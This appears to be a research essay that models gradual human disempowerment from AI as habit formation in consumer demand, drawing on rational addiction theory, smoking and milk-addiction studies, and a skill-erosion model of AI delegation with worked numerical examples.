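# Modeling gradual human disempowerment as habit formation in consumer demand for AI delegation

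## What does it mean to lose control by delegating, and why model it as a habit?

Gradual human disempowerment is a possible slow loss of human control over society as AI systems come to do the work and make the decisions that people used to handle. People hand over this control themselves, one task at a time, usually because the AI is cheaper, faster or better at the job. In the older picture of an AI takeover, a powerful system instead seizes control quickly and against people's wishes.

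Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person could have handled. People lose control when they can no longer steer outcomes that matter to them, individually or through markets and institutions. One way to study how delegation could lead to this is to treat it as a consumer habit. Economists have long modeled goods such as tobacco, where using the good today changes how much a person wants it tomorrow. If AI assistance is also such a good, a series of choices that each make sense for the person choosing could lead to a loss of control that is hard or impossible to undo.

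### The gradual disempowerment thesis

The large-scale version of the worry comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do for two reasons. One is explicit control, through voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems cannot run without people. A firm needs workers, so it has to pay them, and it needs customers, so it has to make things they want. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which somewhat limits how badly it can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit alignment, and they think it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

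AI can gradually remove the need for people. When a machine does a job for less, the employer keeps fewer workers. Wages then make up a smaller part of national income, and people matter less as customers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented, much like a state funded by oil. The companies that gain can spend some of their profits on lobbying and persuasion, which makes further replacement easier. A firm or government that holds back risks losing to a rival that does not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could end in an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

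In this argument, people could lose control even if AI systems followed every instruction and never revolted or conspired. The blogger thezvi makes this point at length in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said much the same in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. In that interview, Duvenaud also put the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70–80%. This estimate is his personal judgement and isn't based on a model.

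The claim that a state will stop listening to people once it no longer needs their work is the step most open to doubt. Even thezvi, who accepts the disempowerment thesis and thinks the case for it has been understated, does not find the link between taxes and representation very important. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike, rebel or not turn up. According to thezvi, the economist Tyler Cowen resisted the thesis for another reason, arguing that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. The reply is that owners will let their systems act alone, since an owner who insists on approving everything will be slower than one who doesn't. That reply is a prediction about delegation, and it connects the argument about whole civilisations to the smaller question of what one person does with an assistant.

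### Skill, option and influence

People who worry about "losing control" to AI often run together three losses that can happen separately.

Losing unaided skill, meaning how well a person performs without AI, need not reduce their control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count a person as disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. On this definition, losing a skill matters only if it leads to one of these failures. A person can also lose control while keeping the skill. Someone who cares about a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view,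 they have lost some control over the outcome, even though they could still have written it themselves.

A person can also lose the practical option to decide without AI. A buyer may know how to compare suppliers but be unable to do it, because the records sit inside the AI system or because the job now allows ten minutes for what used to take a day. This loss is hard to see from outside, since the person often keeps the formal right to decide. Tony Bader, in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), describes a procurement director who approves the final choice from a list of suppliers that an AI has already ranked. The director can still say no, but the ranking has largely determined which suppliers get any attention.

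People can also lose collective influence over markets and the state, which is the loss Kulveit and colleagues mostly have in mind. They could keep their skills and their freedom to make private decisions, yet find that their work, spending and votes no longer have any effect. Conversely, they could lose a skill such as map reading and still hold elections as well as before.

The losses can reinforce one another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent imagines people delegating more and more to tools from the same two companies, so that the users think less well and the owners of the tools gain influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which delegation weakens human capacity, people with weakened capacity cannot contest what institutions do, and the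 loss therefore becomes permanent. The claim that these people cannot contest institutions is too strong as it stands. People who are bad at a task can still hire someone who is good at it, go to court, or vote for a party that promises to act. The chain needs an argument that those routes close as well.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a suitably strict definition of permanent disempowerment, which requires that people lose meaningful influence and permanently lose every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI does not meet this definition, and neither does a period of delegation that people could end.

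### How good advice feeds the habit

Suppose a tired office worker asks an AI assistant where to eat, and the restaurant is good. A week later, the worker asks it which of two suppliers' quotes to accept, and that choice turns out well too.

Each time the assistant advises well, the person has more reason to trust it and one less chance to practise choosing. The next time a choice comes up, asking looks a little better than before and deciding alone looks a little worse, so the person delegates again and the gap widens. Bad advice would break this loop, because the person would notice and go back to their own judgement. At every step, asking is the better option given what the person knows and can do at the time.

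The obvious objection is that people have always delegated. They rely on maps, calculators and doctors, and few of them regret never developing those skills themselves. They can spend the time they save on dinner on something more important.

This is a good objection, and I think any fair reader should accept it for a lot of everyday delegation. There are two replies, one stronger than the other. The first is that a calculator takes over only arithmetic, while a general assistant can take over deciding what to do, which comes up everywhere. The second is that an assistant's mistakes can be harder to notice. You learn that a map is wrong when it puts you in the wrong town, but you will probably never find out that an assistant picked a slightly worse supplier.

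Doctors are a difficult case for both replies. They exercise judgement on their patients' behalf, and patients often cannot tell good treatment from bad. That arrangement is tolerable because other people keep the skill to judge a doctor's work, so a patient can get a second opinion and a licensing board can strike off a bad doctor. Delegating to AI looks more worrying if the people who would do the checking are delegating too. No single user can see this from their own experience, because it depends on what everyone does.

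One can consistently think the loop is likely and serious long-term harm much less likely. The loop requires only that people trust the assistant more after it succeeds and lose some practice when they stop doing a task themselves. Lasting harm also requires that the lost skill matters, that the assistant fails or changes in a way that makes the person need that skill again, and that relearning it is slow or difficult.

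Sharma and colleagues provide some direct evidence of what the bad cases look like. They used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In one pattern, users asked for complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, appeared to send them nearly word for word, and came straight back for the next one. Some later regretted messages they had sent. Severe cases are rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort the user's view of reality, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The finding more relevant to the loop comes from separate data on conversations that users rated. Those with moderate or severe potential to disempower got a thumbs-up more often than average. The people who leave ratings may be unusual, and some of them may just like deferring to someone. Still, if users approve most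 of the exchanges that could harm them, their satisfaction in the moment is a poor warning signal.

### How many people delegate, and what

More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). What they use it for has changed quickly. OpenAI has software sort a million messages a month from adults' personal accounts by topic, and the journalist Luis Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, worked through the results:

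| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Use can rise even as its share falls, because the total can grow at the same time. The sample also leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it probably understates work and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges. Among firms, 8.7% used AI in 2023 and 20.2% did two years later, according to OECD figures that Bader cites.

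Work requests are the most relevant to the supplier example. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that making decisions and solving problems was the largest category of work requests in the United States in early 2026, at 21.6%. The same category made up 19.4% in Germany. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of American work requests in a year.

None of these figures measures delegation as defined above. OpenAI sorts messages by purpose and counts a message as "asking" when the user wants information or advice to be better informed or make a better decision. This category would probably include both a buyer who asks for each supplier's delivery record and then thinks it over, and one who asks which supplier to pick and then picks it, although the first has delegated little and the second has delegated the decision.

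OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes closest to showing the loop. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. A habit would produce that pattern, but so would users gradually learning what a useful tool can do, or the tool improving over those months. The count of task types is also cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

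### Some vocabulary from economics

To say anything more precise about the loop, a few terms are necessary.

A stock is a quantity that builds up and runs down over time. Unaided skill, s, is a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse, and S̄ is the highest level of it a given person can reach. The habit stock, h, is a running total of past use that fades over time and changes the value of present use. The variable a is the share of all tasks that a person delegates.

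Take some invented numbers. Suppose a tenth of the habit stock fades each week, and a person delegates half of their tasks, so a = 0.5. Then

next week's h = 0.9 × this week's h + 0.5

Starting from zero, *h* reaches about 3.3 after ten weeks and then rises slowly towards 5. At 5, the weekly fading (0.5) cancels the weekly addition (0.5), so *h* stops changing. A level that no longer changes once a person reaches it is called a steady state. It need not be a good outcome, since a person can settle at one they would never have chosen at the outset. The example holds *a* fixed, but in a real habit a larger *h* raises *a*, and this feedback produces most of the interesting behaviour.

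The discount rate, r, is how fast a person's concern for the future falls with delay. At 5% a year, a loss of $100 ten years from now weighs about as much as a loss of $61 today. At 30% a year, it weighs about as much as a loss of $7. So an impatient person can know they are losing their skill and still do nothing about it, which is sensible by their own standards.

An internality is a harm that people do to their future selves and fail to weigh when they choose. If delegating leaves a buyer unable to judge a quote alone in three years, that harm is an internality if the buyer never considered it, but not if they considered it and decided the time saved was worth more. An externality is a harm that falls on other people instead of the chooser. Suppose most buyers in an industry stop judging suppliers themselves. A good supplier whom the assistant ranks low then loses business, and fewer people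 can notice that the ranking is wrong, but no single buyer bears these harms.

### What a habit model can and cannot carry

Habit models fit the loop because it shares their defining feature, that past use changes the value of present use. They also allow for different kinds of people. In the rational-addiction model, for instance, a far-sighted person can knowingly build up a habit, so a strong habit alone doesn't prove that anyone made an error. Economists who care about AI risk have reason to want models this precise. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide to research topics, calls for models of gradual disempowerment and lists as an open question which incentives drive it for firms, governments and individuals.

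A habit model describes individual behaviour. It is one way to formalise the worry, but it differs from the original thesis, which rests mainly on institutions and competition. Sharma and colleagues similarly distinguish the situations they measured from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Explaining how many private habits lead to a collective loss requires a further model of how people's choices affect one another, and economists have no single accepted model of the whole process.

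Habits of delegation and loss of control could each occur without the other. People might form strong habits of delegating to AI and still keep their influence over elections and markets. A firm might also replace its purchasing staff with AI because a rival has already done so. Habit may play no part in that decision, and the staff who lost their jobs never delegated anything.

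## How does economics explain a habit that a rational person chooses?

The standard economic model of choice over time leaves out habits by assuming that what people consumed yesterday has no effect on what they want today. Economists have long known that this is unrealistic. *Habits Revealed* (Crawford, 2009) recounts Paul Samuelson's 1952 remark that the wine he drank yesterday could change how he chose between wine and milk today.

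Habit models drop this assumption, but they differ in whether people foresee the effects of their habits. *Habits, Rationality and Myopia in the Life Cycle Consumption Function* distinguishes rational habits, where people know that today's consumption will change what they want later, from myopic habits, where they don't. An outsider might see the same growing reliance on an AI assistant in both groups, although only the people with rational habits would have foreseen it.

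### Habits that nobody plans

*Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (Pollak, 1970) set out a classic myopic model. People need a minimum amount of each good, and the minimum rises with how much of it they consumed last time. After covering their minimums, they divide the rest of their money as they please. The model is myopic because people ignore how today's consumption affects tomorrow's minimum.

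Suppose someone's minimum number of coffees a week is 2 plus half of last week's number, and they buy 3 more than the minimum. If they had 5 coffees last week, they will have 7.5 this week, then 8.75, and will eventually settle at 10. If coffee then becomes more expensive and they buy only 2 more than the minimum, they will drop to 9 in the first week, then 8.5, and eventually settle at 8. The long-run response to the price is twice the immediate one, even though this person never thinks about the future. So a response that grows over time is evidence of a habit, but not of foresight.

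The level where someone settles may not be the level they really want. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had conjectured that a single set of long-run tastes lies behind such settled behaviour, but Pollak produced a counterexample in a later paper, *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*.

### Seeing the habit coming

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) assumes that people have foresight. Its "rational" person has stable tastes and follows a consistent plan that maximizes lifetime satisfaction, giving less weight to later years. This is a weak sense of "rational", since it includes someone who barely cares about next year.

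In the model, the habit stock, h, follows this equation:

dh/dt = c − d·h

dh/dt is the speed at which the stock changes, c is the amount used per year, and d is the rate at which the stock fades. For AI delegation, the share of tasks delegated, a, would replace c.

A far-sighted person considers what Becker and Murphy call the full price of a good, which is its market price plus the money value of its later effects. Suppose one unit of use today adds one unit of stock, which then fades at rate d, and each unit of stock does $1 of harm a year. Holding later use fixed, the total harm is worth 1/(r + d) dollars today, where r is the person's discount rate. With d = 0.2, that is $4 for a patient person (r = 0.05) and $1.67 for an impatient one (r = 0.4). If the good sells for $10, its full price is $14 for the patient person and $11.67 for the impatient one, even though both know exactly what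 it will do to them.

When the stock built up by past use is useful, its later benefits lower the good's effective price. Patient people give those benefits more weight, so the good is cheaper for them. Becker and Murphy therefore expect drug addicts to live for the present and joggers to think about the future. Their definition of addiction requires only that using more now leads to using more later, so an addiction need not be harmful, and they count jogging and religion as examples.

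Addiction researchers usually report two effects of past use, and the model can produce both. Reinforcement means that using more now leads to more use in future. Tolerance means that the same amount satisfies less after heavy past use. Both can hold at once. A new coffee drinker's morning might score 10 without coffee and 12 with it, so the cup adds 2. A regular drinker, who gets a headache without coffee, might score 5 without it and 9 with it. The cup now adds 4, although the regular drinker is worse off either way. Delegation could work the same way. A buyer who has stopped comparing quotes may do the job worse alone, which makes the assistant's help more valuable even if the buyer's results are no better than before.

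### When a habit forms, and when it tips

A larger stock makes use more valuable now, but this isn't enough to make a far-sighted person use more, because the full price may rise too. To find out which effect wins, Becker and Murphy use a quadratic payoff, F. It gives the person's net benefit per year from use c and stock h, after paying for the good and allowing for any effect on earnings. Three numbers describe its shape:

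- F_cc is how the value of one more unit of use changes as use rises. It is negative, since each extra unit is worth less than the one before.
- F_hh is how the effect of one more unit of stock changes as the stock rises. A negative value means that harm accelerates (or that benefits tail off).
- F_ch is how much one more unit of stock adds to the value of one more unit of use.

Now give the person one extra unit of stock. Using the good today becomes more valuable by F_ch. It also becomes more costly later, because harm accelerates and today's use adds to a stock that is already higher. This extra cost shrinks over time for three reasons: the extra unit of stock fades at rate d, the effect of today's use also fades at rate d, and the person discounts the future at rate r. Adding it up over all future years gives −F_hh/(r + 2d). The person uses more if the gain is larger than the cost, which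 means

(r + 2d)·F_ch > −F_hh

This condition is called adjacent complementarity. Impatience (a high r) and fast fading (a high d) both make it easier to satisfy, because they make future harm count for less.

A habit that meets the condition can still settle down or run away. With d = 0.2, each extra unit of stock loses 0.2 units a year through fading. If it also leads the person to use less than 0.2 extra units a year, the stock drifts back to where it was. If it leads them to use more than 0.2, the stock keeps growing. Becker and Murphy turn this into a test. A steady state is stable only if B is positive, where

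B = d(r + d) + [F_hh + (r + 2d)·F_ch]/F_cc

Near a steady state, the gap between the stock and its steady level changes at the rate λ = [r − √(r² + 4B)]/2. The gap closes if B is positive, because λ is then negative, and widens if B is negative. One extra unit of stock changes yearly use by d + λ.

The table applies these formulas to invented numbers, with d = 0.2, F_cc = −1 and F_hh = −0.16 throughout.

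| r | F_ch (gain now) | Added future cost | B | Extra yearly use per extra unit of stock | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.05 | No habit |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 | Stable habit |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.024 | 0.27 | Tipping point |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.039 | 0.03 | Weak, stable habit |

When F_ch is 0.15, past use makes today's use more attractive in the moment, but the person sees the rising future cost and cuts back slightly. At 0.30, they form a habit that settles. At 0.38, an extra unit of the stock of past use leads to 0.27 units of extra use, which is more than fading removes, so the steady state becomes a tipping point. Cutting the discount rate to 0.05 makes the steady state stable again, even with the same good and the same tastes, because the future cost rises from 0.20 to 0.36 and almost cancels the gain in immediate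 appeal.

People who start out almost alike can grow further apart if a tipping point lies between them. Suppose the tipping point is a stock of 100, and one person starts at 90 and another at 110. With the tipping-point numbers from the table, their stocks are about 79 and 121 after ten years, and 56 and 144 after twenty. Each person is following the best available plan by their own standards.

A person may act on a discount rate r of 0.4, which makes a loss next year count for about a third less than a loss today, without being impatient in the ordinary sense. Becker and Murphy suggest that someone who doesn't discount the future at all but has a limited time left behaves roughly as if r were one divided by the remaining years. They had the end of life in mind, but if the same approximation holds for a skill that is useful only at work, a buyer two and a half years from retirement would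 have r = 0.4.

### Four predictions

People near a tipping point move away from it, either by giving up the good or by using more of it, so few should stay at low or moderate levels of use. With a purely quadratic payoff, use among those who increase it would grow without limit, but Becker and Murphy show that if complementarity weakens as the stock grows, there is also a stable steady state at a high level. Use of a strongly addictive good should then cluster near zero and at some high level. Becker and Murphy give cigarettes and cocaine as examples. Alcohol use is spread more evenly, presumably because alcohol is not addictive for many people.

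The model also predicts that permanent price changes affect use more than temporary ones. If the price rises permanently by one unit for the stable habit in the table, use falls by about 1.2 units at once and by 3 units in the long run, because each cut lowers the stock and so makes the next cut easier. Without a habit (F_ch = 0.15), use falls by about 0.9 at first and then recovers slightly, for a long-run fall of 0.75. A temporary price rise reduces use less because the person expects to go back to using the good, which makes use today more worthwhile. For the same reason, a rational person starts cutting back as soon as they learn that the price will rise next year. Pollak's myopic consumers would not react until the price rose, so economists can use this difference to test for foresight.

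Price changes can have much larger effects near a tipping point. A permanent price cut lowers the stock of past use above which use keeps growing, so some people who would have gradually stopped now increase their use instead. If AI delegation has tipping points, even a small cut in the price of AI could lead some people to delegate much more.

A temporary shock can start a lasting habit in much the same way. Becker and Murphy describe a person who takes up heroin or drink during a stressful posting in Vietnam and builds up a large enough stock to stay hooked after coming home. Most of the American soldiers who became addicted there stopped after they returned, but many did not, and some moved from drugs to alcohol. For delegation, the shock could be a staff shortage. A buyer who lets an assistant choose suppliers for three months during the shortage could build up a stock above the tipping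 point, and would then have no reason to go back to choosing them personally when it ended.

The last prediction is that strong addictions end abruptly. If F_ch is large enough (above 0.40 with the numbers in the table), there is a critical stock at which the best plan jumps. Just above it, the person plans to use a lot in future, which makes using a lot today worthwhile, while just below it they plan to quit and so have much less reason to use today. A small change that puts someone below the critical stock can therefore make them stop completely. Becker and Murphy conclude that a person who quits "cold turkey" is accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, so weak will isn't needed to explain it. They also explain failed attempts to quit as rational experiments by someone looking for a less painful method.

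### Do smokers look ahead?

Becker and Murphy's early evidence came from smoking. Cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the first US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking, published in 1964. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, although the harm to them lay decades ahead. This counts against the idea that most smokers ignore the future entirely, but it doesn't show that they follow a lifetime plan, since worry about cancer is enough to make a smoker cut down.

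In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1990) ran a more direct test with yearly cigarette sales per person in American states from 1955 to 1985. Taxes made up about a fifth of the retail price on average and varied widely between states and over time, which helped the researchers isolate the effect of price. They also corrected for smuggling from low-tax states.

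They estimated how smoking in one year depends on the current price and on smoking in the years before and after. A simple correlation would be misleading because local culture might keep smoking high in a state for decades, making the figures for adjacent years similar even without any habit. So they used only the part of past and future smoking that they could predict from prices, taxes and the other factors in their model.

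They found that a permanent 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% at first and by 7.5% in the long run. If the price rises by 10% for only one year, smoking falls by 3% in that year, 1.5% in the year after, and about 0.7% in the year before. Frank Chaloupka's study of individual smokers, which they cite, also found a larger response in the long run, more than twice the short-run one.

The 4% and 7.5% figures are the best known, but a myopic habit could produce them just as well, as the coffee example shows. The evidence for foresight is the 0.7% fall before the price changes. This is by far the smallest of the effects, and other results from the same study weaken the case for foresight. The estimates imply that smokers give next year's welfare only 31% to 64% of the weight they give this year's, which Becker and colleagues themselves call implausible. They suggest that the data understate how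 much smokers care about the future because smokers cannot foresee prices perfectly. When they modelled the habit stock as fading gradually instead of vanishing after a year, future prices had essentially no effect. Future smoking still helped to explain present smoking, so they still rejected pure myopia.

### The trouble with milk

*An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the same kind of test to goods that nobody considers addictive. Using Canadian national data, it found apparent rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

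The likely explanation is that national consumption changes slowly. If Canadians drink nearly the same amount of milk every year, last year's and next year's figures both predict this year's very well. The method is supposed to correct for this similarity, but Auld and Grootendorst showed with simulated data that it often fails. It tends to give false evidence of addiction when consumption is very steady, or when prices respond even slightly to demand. They concluded that researchers often can't use yearly totals to distinguish rational addiction from ordinary persistence.

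The main reply, *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2021), attributes the paradox to the usual equation, which uses next year's consumption to help explain this year's. Infinitely many consumption paths satisfy that equation. All but one eventually diverge, and a rational person would choose the one that settles down. Dragone and Raggi derived an equation for that path alone. It explains this year's consumption by last year's consumption and by past, present and future prices. In their simulations, this equation correctly distinguished rational addiction from mere persistence.

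Dragone and Raggi then returned to the same Canadian data. Consumption of all four goods was persistent, but only cigarette consumption showed a statistically significant response to next year's price. They conclude that cigarettes are rationally addictive and that milk, eggs and oranges are not.

This is a real improvement, but it doesn't settle the matter. The estimated effect of next year's price was twice as large for milk as for cigarettes, though in the opposite direction. The milk estimate failed the test because it was too imprecise, so it cannot show that milk drinkers ignore future prices. The cigarette result also has another possible explanation, which Becker and colleagues had raised about their own data. Where people are turning against smoking, smoking may already be low and the government may soon raise the tax. Low smoking would then come before high prices even if no smoker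 looked ahead.

Tests on individual households avoid some of these problems. Crawford checked whether any well-behaved set of tastes could explain a household's purchases, without assuming a particular formula for those tastes. The household data fit rational choice considerably better when the test allowed for habits. But some households' purchases fit at least three different economic models, so a good fit cannot show that a household plans its habits. Crawford also warns that adding up purchases over long periods smooths them, which can look like habit.

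Someone who delegated a lot to AI last month will probably delegate a lot this month, but that could be because of habit or because their job contains many tasks that AI does well. To show a habit, researchers would need an outside change that altered people's past use without altering their current needs. They could show foresight as well if people changed their use before an announced change took effect.

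### Is this how addicts choose?

Other critics think the theory is wrong about people, however well it fits the sales figures. The most prominent is the philosopher Jon Elster, who reviewed a book of Becker's essays in *More than Enough* (Elster, 1997). He has argued in several writings that Becker's approach treats preferences incoherently and conflicts with how addicts behave. Many addicts are torn about their addiction and want help to control themselves. Some drinkers take disulfiram, a drug that makes alcohol unpleasant, to restrict their later choices. A person with a consistent plan has no reason to do this, since they already expect to do what they think best. Models of limited self-control are meant to explain such behaviour.

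The economist Ole Rogeberg finds rational addiction theories absurd. In a message that Gelman (2009) published on his statistics blog, Rogeberg mocked the idea that people inject more and more heroin because they have worked out the optimal way to adjust their "addiction stocks". In his academic paper *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously*, he argues that these theories rest on wildly inaccurate assumptions, that economists defend them with made-to-order stories, and that no evidence could refute them.

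Becker and Murphy had anticipated some of this criticism. Critics of an earlier version of their theory had said that it made addicts happy, when real addicts are often miserable. They replied that people often become addicted because of a terrible event, such as a death or a divorce, and would be even unhappier without the drug. They also compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the benefits exceed the costs.

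The reply about unhappiness is good because it shows that misery alone cannot refute the model. The comparison with marriage is much weaker, because a single person may not have met anyone suitable, while a smoker can quit without anyone else's consent. The comparison also doesn't explain why some drinkers take disulfiram.

Rogeberg's charge that nothing could refute the theory is too strong if it covers every version. Becker and Murphy predicted that people would cut back before an expected price rise, which could have proved false, and Smith and Tasnádi (2007), in *A Theory of Natural Addiction*, judge that later studies have largely supported the prediction. But the complaint about made-to-order stories has some force, because with enough freedom to add stocks, one could fit almost any pattern of use. For example, the basic model cannot produce binges, so Becker and Murphy add a second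 stock. An overeater then has both a weight and an "eating capital" that fades faster, and the two together can generate cycles of overeating and dieting.

Even if the model correctly predicts how addicts respond to prices, that cannot show that they are following a plan they endorse. Dragone and Raggi note that a version of the model in which people lack self-control also predicts that smokers will respond to announced tax rises, and that no sharp test separates it from the original.

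The dispute matters most when economists use the model to judge whether people are better off. Rogeberg (2020) points out in *Addiction Classics* that if addiction carries out a rational plan, it needs no more attention from governments than any other purchase. For *Acceptance of unsupported claims about reality*, Rogeberg and Melberg (2011) surveyed researchers who had published peer-reviewed work on the theory. Of those who replied, 27% thought it provided evidence that addictions really are a series of rational, welfare-maximising choices, but 56% thought it offered relevant insights into welfare and policy. It is hard to see how the theory could tell us much about addicts' welfare if it is wrong about why they use drugs.

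In *A defence of absurd theories in economics*, Rogeberg and Nordberg (2005) argue that a model with plainly false assumptions can still be a useful way to combine facts, as long as economists draw only conclusions that follow from those facts. By this standard, economists could use Becker and Murphy's model to work out how fast delegation would grow if past use raises present use by a certain amount, but not to show that the people who delegate are content with where they end up.

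Most economists who have tried to improve on Becker and Murphy's model keep adjacent complementarity and change something else, such as how well people foresee the consequences or control themselves. Smith and Tasnádi ask why the property should exist at all, and argue that it can arise from simple learning. An animal that finds a food rewarding has reason to seek out more of it, and opiates exploit the brain chemistry that evolved for this purpose. A person who asks an AI assistant for advice and gets a good answer also learns that asking is useful. If such learning is enough to produce adjacent complementarity, delegation could become a habit without any craving or withdrawal.

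## Would a fully informed person let AI erode their own skill?

A person who knows exactly how AI will affect their skill may still let the skill fade, if the output they gain now is worth more to them than the output they lose later. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, work out when this happens. Their equations are a special case of Becker and Murphy's model of addiction, although Caosun and Aral never describe AI use as an addiction.

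### The model

In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker's output per year is

output = (1 − a)s + (A + b·s − g·a)a

The first part covers the tasks the worker keeps, where output depends on unaided skill, s. The second part covers the delegated share, a. Here, A is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, and b measures how much the AI's value depends on the user's skill. A doctor who can recognise a bad diagnosis gets more out of a diagnostic tool than someone who can't, so b is high for that tool. Finally, g makes each further bit of delegation worth less than the one before.

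Skill changes according to

ds/dt = k[S̄(1 − a) − s]

A person's skill moves towards its maximum, S̄, if they delegate nothing, and towards half of S̄ if they delegate half of their work. The rate, k, is the same for learning and forgetting. At k = 0.3, skill covers half of the remaining distance in about 2.3 years.

The worker knows both equations and chooses how much to delegate so that total output, discounted at rate r, is as large as possible.

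### Missing skill as a habit stock

Caosun and Aral do not connect any of this to rational addiction, but the connection takes only a few lines of algebra. Let m = S̄ − s be the skill a person could have but doesn't. Because S̄ is fixed, m rises exactly as fast as s falls, so

dm/dt = k·S̄·a − k·m

This is Becker and Murphy's equation for the habit stock, dh/dt = c − d·h, with missing skill in place of h, k·S̄·a in place of current use c, and k in place of the decay rate d. Delegation adds to the stock of missing skill, and practice reduces it.

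Replacing s with S̄ − m in the output equation gives

output = S̄ − m + [A − (1 − b)S̄]a + (1 − b)·m·a − g·a²

Delegation is habit-forming exactly when b is below 1. In that case, the term (1 − b)·m·a makes delegating more valuable with each unit of missing skill. Becker and Murphy's condition compares this effect with any acceleration in future harm. There is none here because the equation has no m² term, so the condition reduces to 1 − b > 0.

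If the buyer who compares suppliers' quotes loses one unit of skill, output falls by 1 on work done alone and by b on delegated work. With b = 0.5, delegated output falls only half as much, so the buyer has more reason to delegate. With b = 1.5, delegated output falls more than output on work done alone, perhaps because the buyer can no longer tell when the assistant's ranking is wrong. The buyer then delegates less, and the skill starts to come back.

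Nobody can observe b directly. Caosun and Aral suggest that b is probably low if juniors use a tool more heavily than experienced colleagues on the same task. They also applied a stand-in for b, a rating of how much judgement an occupation needs, to existing experiments. Among the seven with enough data, the rating separated the three in which AI helped weaker workers more from the two in which it helped stronger workers more. This gives some support for using b to sort short-run results, but five experiments are few, and the exercise doesn't test whether skill fades as the model predicts.

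### A loss worth choosing

Suppose the buyer has A = b = g = S̄ = 1, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1. Without AI, the buyer would produce 1 unit a year forever, which is worth 10 units today.

The full price of delegation follows from the same formula as in Becker and Murphy's model. Each lost unit of skill reduces output by a total of 1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 2.5 units. Delegating everything would destroy skill at a rate of 0.3 units a year, so the full price is 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. When the buyer already delegates a share a of the work, delegating slightly more adds to today's output at a rate of 1 − 2a. The buyer delegates until this gain falls to 0.75, at a = 0.125, whereas someone who ignored the future would delegate half of the work.

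| Years after adoption | Skill | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.109 |
| 3 | 0.926 | 1.035 |
| 6.9 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.881 | 0.991 |
| Long run | 0.875 | 0.984 |

After about seven years, the buyer produces less than they would have without AI, and this never reverses. Yet the path is worth 10.16 today, against 10 without AI, because the gains come before the losses. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. They also show that, whatever the exact formulas, long-run output falls whenever a little AI use adds to output today but eventually takes away more through lost skill.

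The example has b = 1, so it contains no habit. The buyer delegates 12.5% of the work every year, however much skill has been lost. A habit is neither necessary nor sufficient for a steady-state loss. The loss here is only 1.6% of output, and Caosun and Aral say that long-run shortfalls of this kind are typically small. A society of such buyers would be slightly poorer and less skilled, but it would not be disempowered.

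The size of the loss depends heavily on how fast skill fades. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) interprets earlier studies of disuse as implying half-lives of weeks to months for cognitive skills, far shorter than 2.3 years. With a half-life of six months, the buyer would feel the loss almost at once. The price of delegation would rise from 0.75 to 0.93, the buyer would delegate only about 3% of the work, and long-run output would fall by 0.1%. An informed person therefore gives up more of the skills that fade slowly, because most of the loss comes late enough to discount. In this model, skills that fade fast are also relearned fast, which may be too optimistic.

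*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a separate model that suggests the opposite. In that model, more AI assistance can lower productivity only if people forget quickly enough. This is probably because its agents choose what is best in their current state without planning ahead, so fast forgetting hurts them more, whereas people who plan ahead would respond to it by delegating less.

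### Five regimes

Caosun and Aral sort uses of AI into five regimes by how much an informed person would delegate and whether long-run output is above or below its level without AI. The jobs in the table are their examples, but the numbers are new calculations from their equations, with b = S̄ = 1, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1.

| Regime | Example job | A | g | Share delegated | Long-run output (1 without AI) |
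| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adoption | Plumbing | 0.7 | 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
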